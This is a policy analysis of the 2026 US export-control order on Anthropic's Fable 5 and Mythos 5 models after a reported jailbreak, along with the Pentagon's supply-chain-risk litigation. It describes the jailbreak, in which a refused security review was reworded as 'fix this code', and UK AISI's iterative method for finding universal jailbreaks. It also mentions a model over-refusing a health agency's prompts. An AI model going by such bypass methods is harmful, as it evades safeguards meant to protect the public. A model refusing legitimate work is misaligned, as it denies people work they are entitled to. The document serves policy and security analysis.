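David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and by then co-chair of the President's science and technology council, gave its account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking ability. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order only after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

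Anthropic described the same finding as a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

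The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report, so she isn't an entirely independent source. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which worked, and they used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

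People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a different description in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They said Amazon was worried that Fable would write "proofs of concept", small programs showing that a flaw can be exploited. The two descriptions overlap, because a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack and confirm that it fails. Running the same script on an unrepaired copy shows that the attack works. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement hadn't mentioned.

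Officials also had worries that had little to do with Amazon. Lutnick wrote in his letter that they feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

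According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak.

The scope of the order also suggests that the jailbreak was only part of the reason. A flaw in Fable 5's filters doesn't make Mythos 5 any more dangerous, because Mythos 5 has fewer filters. If officials feared that the models were reaching the wrong people, that would explain why the letter covered both.

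Critics suspected a worse motive. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The public evidence can't settle this, and the administration did not publish its technical case, which could have ruled out the suspicion.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

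### The comparison tests and the new filter

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could also identify them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Every model it tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic is a party to the dispute and chose the tests, but Moussouris also thought the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, though they hadn't read Amazon's report.

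These tests show that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but not that the technique is. The researchers used known and planted flaws, apparently easy ones, so even a perfect bypass could have revealed only what weaker models could already do. A more important test would be to say "fix this code" about a program containing a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable repaired the flaw, the repair would show an attacker where it was. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't report a test on harder code.

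Anthropic and the government worked on the problem together after the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only that technique, so a reviewer can't use it to judge how the classifier handles a reworded version. Anthropic also says that what gets past the classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

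The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, and that number matters because harmless requests far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose users send Fable a million debugging requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks stops 99. If it also blocks an extra 1% of harmless requests, it sends about 10,000 of them to a weaker model. Moussouris had warned that nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software.

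CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that is CAISI's view, it is awkward for the administration, because the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order. But strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness, so the assessment and the order are compatible.

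Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted more than a repair; they wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these, and a method that UK AISI published in February 2026 helps to explain why. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the method. An attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model normally learns nothing from a refusal. So the attacker scrambles a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. The attacker then adds a piece of text to the prompts, adjusts it to raise the score, scrambles the prompts a little less, and repeats. By the end, the prompts are readable and the added text still gets them past the filter.

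In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to the same think tank, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days. A government that requires perfect resistance to jailbreaks would therefore have to keep every capable model off the market.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority, his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. Their letter, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asks who in the administration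 would decide when access could return. This suggests that even interested members of Congress didn't know six days into the shutdown.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, though Fable 5 stayed offline. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

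The more dangerous product therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because they could check a list of a hundred organisations but not the public. But they could have drawn up such a list on 12 June, and the delay left defenders without their best tool for two weeks.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations, and was still negotiating over its other partners, including the foreign ones. The withdrawal letter set conditions, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department could bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic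 broke its commitments. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is surprising because Executive Order 14409, signed four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing under its own review process.

### The legal basis

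The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind American controls on civilian technology with military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's letter relied on one provision of the Act and one of the regulations, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert cited by Reuters said Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

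BIS tells the company in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and isn't normally published. BIS doesn't have to invite comments first, as it usually would for a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters named specific customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

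Each provision seems to lack something the order needed. Section 744.22 can be used quickly, but it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and it is hard to see how it covers civilian users elsewhere, such as a dentist in Portugal. Section 4817 is broader, but House members argue in their letter that it requires consultation between agencies and public notice. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that is-informed letters don't need one. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't settle whether section 4817 requires consultation and notice.

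Even if both provisions applied, they would cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. When a foreigner in the United States uses a model, nothing leaves the country, so the department relied on the idea of a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the regulations treat that as an export to India. But the engineer has to "release" the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable is not a release either, because the user sends a prompt and gets a reply but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

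The same problem affects users abroad. BIS had addressed remote use in three advisory opinions, which are its published answers to companies' questions:

- In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It concluded that this service wasn't subject to the regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, in a passage quoted by the software trade group BSA (2023).
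- In January 2011 it added that a foreigner who maintains a cloud provider's servers doesn't thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' data, as Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises. Controlled software or technology that the foreigner could reach was a separate matter and might still need a licence.
- In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) took up software that people use in the cloud without downloading it, and extended the reasoning of 2009 to it. This is the closest of the three to a chatbot.

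Advisory opinions aren't statutes, and an agency can reverse them. But BIS had left these on its website for years, and the cloud industry had relied on them.

Congress was also considering changing the rule. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS didn't already have this power. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief in favour of the idea, describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority. The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud, and the Senate's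 version defines the covered services narrowly, so it might not apply to chatbots even if it passed.

How strong the government's case looks depends on what it says Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| The supposed export | Whom a control would reach | How well it fits existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Anyone sent a copy, and foreign employees who work with the weights directly | Well |
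| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for an attack | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly |

The order depended on the last of these, which is the weakest. The government could argue that use amounts to release because a rival can distil a model from its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy from the regulations. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is imperfect, since distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program, but it suggests that the possibility of extraction isn't enough to count as release.

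Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, found the framework at least plausible on its face. Given the provisions the letter cited, Bullock's view looks more likely to be right about ordinary users. An order limited to weights, or to access from China and Russia, would have been much easier to defend.

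### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement. The American company makes software for lawyers, had built its platform around Fable 5, and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and said the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a model's output is informational material, which Congress has protected from some kinds of sanctions.

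The court never ruled on those arguments. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

She has a point, because an order that lasts 18 days can do a lot of damage and still end before a judge rules on it. A developer also has good reasons to negotiate instead of suing, especially one that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the June order's pathway. Until a court rules against those tools, that warning will be effective whether or not they are lawful.

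### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. On 3 July, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on a fuller draft. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below.

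The level comes from adding up scores on four axes. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than the tools they already have. Breadth is how many different tasks or targets the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

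If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon or if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous flaw.

Neither side has published a score for Amazon's finding. Judging by their public statements, they would probably score it like this:

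| Axis | Anthropic | The government |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because much weaker models gave the same results | High, because it opens the way to Mythos-level hacking |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked only routine repair work | High, because anyone can say "fix this code" about any program |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because the researchers needed several manual steps | High, because the prompt takes no skill |
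| Discoverability | Low, because Amazon reported it privately | Full marks, because it is an everyday request |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

The government has the stronger argument on discoverability. The draft gives the highest score to any technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and Anthropic described this one in its own statement on the night of the shutdown. Anthropic has the stronger evidence on ease of weaponisation, at least for the attack Amazon carried out. Breadth is harder to judge without trying the prompt on many more programs.

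None of this would change Anthropic's result, because its zero for capability gain ends the scoring. The dispute therefore depends on whether the technique could make Fable find or exploit something that other available tools couldn't. The draft uses Log4Shell as an example, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it that month, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's test material contained flaws that other tools could already find, as they can Log4Shell today. The government feared that the technique could reveal a severe flaw that other tools couldn't yet find, and only a test on harder code would show whether that fear was justified.

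The same draft partly supports the government. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Fixing simple flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. But developing exploits is high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to refuse high-risk requests. The draft also says that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one demonstration in Amazon's report was arguably a small example of automatic exploit generation, so Fable's filters may have failed to block something they were meant to block, even though the failure gave nobody any new ability.

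Another weakness of the scale is that the developer would usually apply it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several labs, says that labs listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity and decide for themselves when to fix them (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). A developer that wants to keep selling its model has a reason to score capability gain as zero, so an outside tester should score at least that axis.

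The Center for a New American Security published a rival scale on 26 June. Like Anthropic's draft, it has four axes, and three of them largely overlap with Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, for a long conversation, or while the model works autonomously over many steps. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth and should probably add one, because taking over a network requires a long series of successful steps, and a jailbreak that works for one reply may not last that long.

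### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic made four commitments to the government on 30 June:

1. Before releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, along with technical staff to help them test both.
2. When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws and share its threat reports before publishing them.
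3. It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Much of the first commitment was already in place, since by Anthropic's account the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of the four includes a deadline or a number, so officials will find it hard to show that Anthropic has broken one. This vagueness is also a problem for Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter lets the department restore the licence requirement if the company doesn't keep its commitments, and vague commitments give him more room to decide whether it has.

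The second commitment most closely addresses what went wrong in June, but it might not have helped. It applies only to "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic thought this one was minor. Under that wording, the company could have received Amazon's report, judged it unimportant and told nobody, and officials would still have heard about it from Jassy. A better rule would require the developer to pass on every report from a credible tester within a day or so, along with its own view of the severity. Anthropic promised a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which would make that feasible.

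### What a better restriction would have needed

The government most needed a test of Amazon's claim by someone other than Amazon or Anthropic. The technique was simple, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already checked the results against GPT-5.5. CAISI could probably have done the same over a weekend, and tried the prompt on harder code as well. The Center for a New American Security proposes a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models, and rate the risk before anyone chose a response. If GPT-5.5 had been just as vulnerable, officials would have had to restrict both models or neither. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because none had passed the bar set by Mythos. That distinction would be reasonable if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level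 abilities, but the two sides disagreed about whether it had.

Officials also should have put their evidence in writing. Anthropic says it had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak when it switched off the models. A company can't fix a flaw in 90 minutes if the government doesn't identify it, although Anthropic had Amazon's report and could have guessed which flaw the government meant.

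The remedy should have been narrower. Anthropic could have sent all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 for a few days, which would have annoyed programmers but left the model working for everyone else. The order could have left out Mythos 5, or exempted its vetted American partners from the start, as the letter of 26 June eventually did. It could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Moussouris recalls that the 2013 international controls on "intrusion software" were so broad that they accidentally covered defenders sharing information about flaws with each other. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions, so the Commerce Department already knew that such controls could hinder defensive work.

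Finally, the letter should have said what would end the restriction. It applied "until further notice", and four members of Congress had to ask what Anthropic needed to do and who would decide. An order that expired after, say, ten days unless officials renewed it with written reasons would have put pressure on both sides to finish the tests and given a court something to review.

There is a real argument for the way officials acted. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks believed, a careful process could have finished after attackers had done the damage. Anthropic could have made time for that process by pausing Fable 5 for a weekend, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. But urgency justifies a short pause much better than an open-ended restriction. Officials could have demanded that Anthropic take the model offline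 for 72 hours while CAISI ran its tests, then lifted the restriction or explained why it had to continue.

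## When the government is also the customer

A government that buys AI models can review them without any special law, because it can refuse to buy a model that fails. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept the company's Claude models out of contractors' defence work as well as the Pentagon's own systems. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the label, and the ban on Claude in Pentagon work is still in force.

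### What a supplier goes through

Ordinary purchasing already involves a long security review. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's review in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version of Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security agencies. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's.

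An agency buying a model mostly wants to know whether it will do the job, while CAISI's testers want to know what harm a stranger could do with it. These aims can conflict, because refusals that reassure people worried about biological weapons can seem like defects to disease scientists. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government later cited the incident against the company in court.

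### Two forbidden uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

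Anthropic's Dario Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

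Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes on 3 March, relying on a four-page risk memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

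### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's basic argument is that Congress makes the law, commanders make military decisions within it, and Amodei, whom nobody elected, should do neither. The department also denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the Pentagon didn't want weapons operating without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

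A restriction can cause trouble even if nobody plans to break it, because the two sides may disagree about what it covers. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier to return a call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object to a later one.

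Restrictions trained into a model are a bigger worry than contract terms, because the Pentagon gains nothing by suing after a model refuses an order during a battle. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the appeals court's opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials reasonably feared a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Testing would catch a common refusal but might miss a rare one.

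### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic objected to being labeled a supply risk. Congress passed the older of the two statutes to keep sabotaged parts out of military systems, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as "foreign intelligence,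 terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The evidence against the company was also weak. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Any AI supplier could do that, and the Pentagon tests every version before using it.

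The Pentagon had a good reason not to rely on Claude for weapons, but its reason for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur was poor. Whether the law required a better one depends on which statute applies.

### Two statutes and two results

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A defence law that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
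| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |
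| Effect now | The court has permanently blocked the designation | The designation remains in force |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

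In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond, and had no basis for calling it an adversary. She also found that Hegseth hadn't explained why less drastic measures wouldn't work, though the statute required him to. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

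In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas traced the ban to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older statute. But he held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the model under the 2018 law, which doesn't require a bad motive. What matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

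Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. Her reading seems better, because Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage if every deliberate change to a product is manipulation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could also cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", so it probably wanted a broader law. But it could have been thinking of saboteurs who don't work for a foreign power.

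The courts disagree more directly about free speech. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei publicly criticised its position, and the D.C. Circuit took this to show that his speech wasn't the reason for the ban. Lin concluded instead that officials were willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company publicly. She also relied on the ban coming a day after Amodei's statement, but this is weak evidence because Hegseth's deadline ran out the same day as the ban. Michael's memo is stronger evidence because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.

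Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November.

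### What the ban does to contractors

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors. The ban applies to contractors through a standard clause that forbids using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor clearly breaks the clause if its engineers use Claude to write code for a missile contract, but it is much less clear whether that contractor can keep an accounting tool that runs on Claude.

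Contractors also receive requests to certify that they don't use Claude, which is hard to promise when it may be built into another supplier's software. National Law Review expects some firms to drop Anthropic entirely rather than work out which uses the ban covers. If many do, a narrow and lawful ban will have much the same effect as the broad one Hegseth had no authority to impose. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only one of the two cases to expose contractors to this risk.

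More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns before Lin's first ruling. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. It had an obvious reason to estimate high, and Lin has blocked the broadest restrictions.

### The other suppliers

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, but it soon had competition. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because he had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information.

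Hegseth's January instruction applies to these companies too. A lab that wants to limit military use can't easily do so by contract, so it has to rely on the model's training or on software around it. After a lab delivers a model for the Pentagon's systems, it may be unable to see how the model is used. For example, Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A limit trained into the model would still work without the lab's monitoring. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, any lab could become a supply chain risk if such a limit blocked something the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

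### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. Biden had used it for the reporting duty in his 2023 order on AI. Hegseth threatened to go further and use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions.

The Act would easily cover an order for more Claude Gov on the existing terms. It is less clear that it would cover an order for Claude on terms that Anthropic offers nobody. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. The Pentagon could argue that a usage policy isn't a term of sale. An order for Anthropic to train a new model without certain refusals would be even harder to justify, because that product doesn't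 exist.

Lawfare noted that the administration apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation, so no court has had to decide the question. Lin treated the threat as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. Her inference is mostly right, because it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army. But a buyer can distrust a supplier it depends on, and distrust matters most in that case.

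### Making contracts depend on review

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more orderly use of the government's buying power: withholding federal contracts from companies whose models fail a security review. This would attach a penalty to failing a voluntary review without requiring companies to hold a licence, and taxpayers can fairly insist that the products they pay for are secure.

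Direct sales give the government little leverage over the biggest labs. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and its reported valuation has passed $900 billion. The threat of losing federal business would be serious only if it also covered contractors' use of a lab's model. It would not influence Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai if they have no federal business, and contractors could still run their open-weight models unless the rule applied to models as well as companies. The proposal would mostly affect large American suppliers, and five of the leading ones already let CAISI test their models.

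Refusing to buy anything from a company because one of its models failed would also treat companies unequally. If a Microsoft model failed, agencies would hardly stop using Windows, so officials would make an exception. But they could easily stop buying from a lab that sells only models. Excluding only the failed model would be fairer.

The February ban gives some idea of what government users could lose. The Treasury lost access to Claude within about a week, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. Agencies could also lose a good tool for finding flaws in their own software. A failed test might have little to do with how they use the model. If testers can jailbreak the public version, criminals could misuse it, but that doesn't make it unsafe for an official summarising benefit claims.

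Officials could easily abuse such a rule while thresholds and results stay secret, because a company couldn't show that its model had passed. At a hearing in Lin's court, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. A safer version would have public criteria, written findings and a chance for the company to reply before it loses any business. The D.C. Circuit required something similar in August for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". A month later, the court held that Anthropic could make its case afterwards, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

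### Tester, customer and judge

The same government tests models, wants to use them, and can penalise the companies that make them. The NSA designates the covered models and also uses them. According to news reports that Lin cited, it began deploying Mythos in the spring, while its parent department, the Pentagon, was under orders to remove Anthropic's products. An agency in this position might judge a model it wants too leniently, or use a bad result to bargain for better terms. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had.

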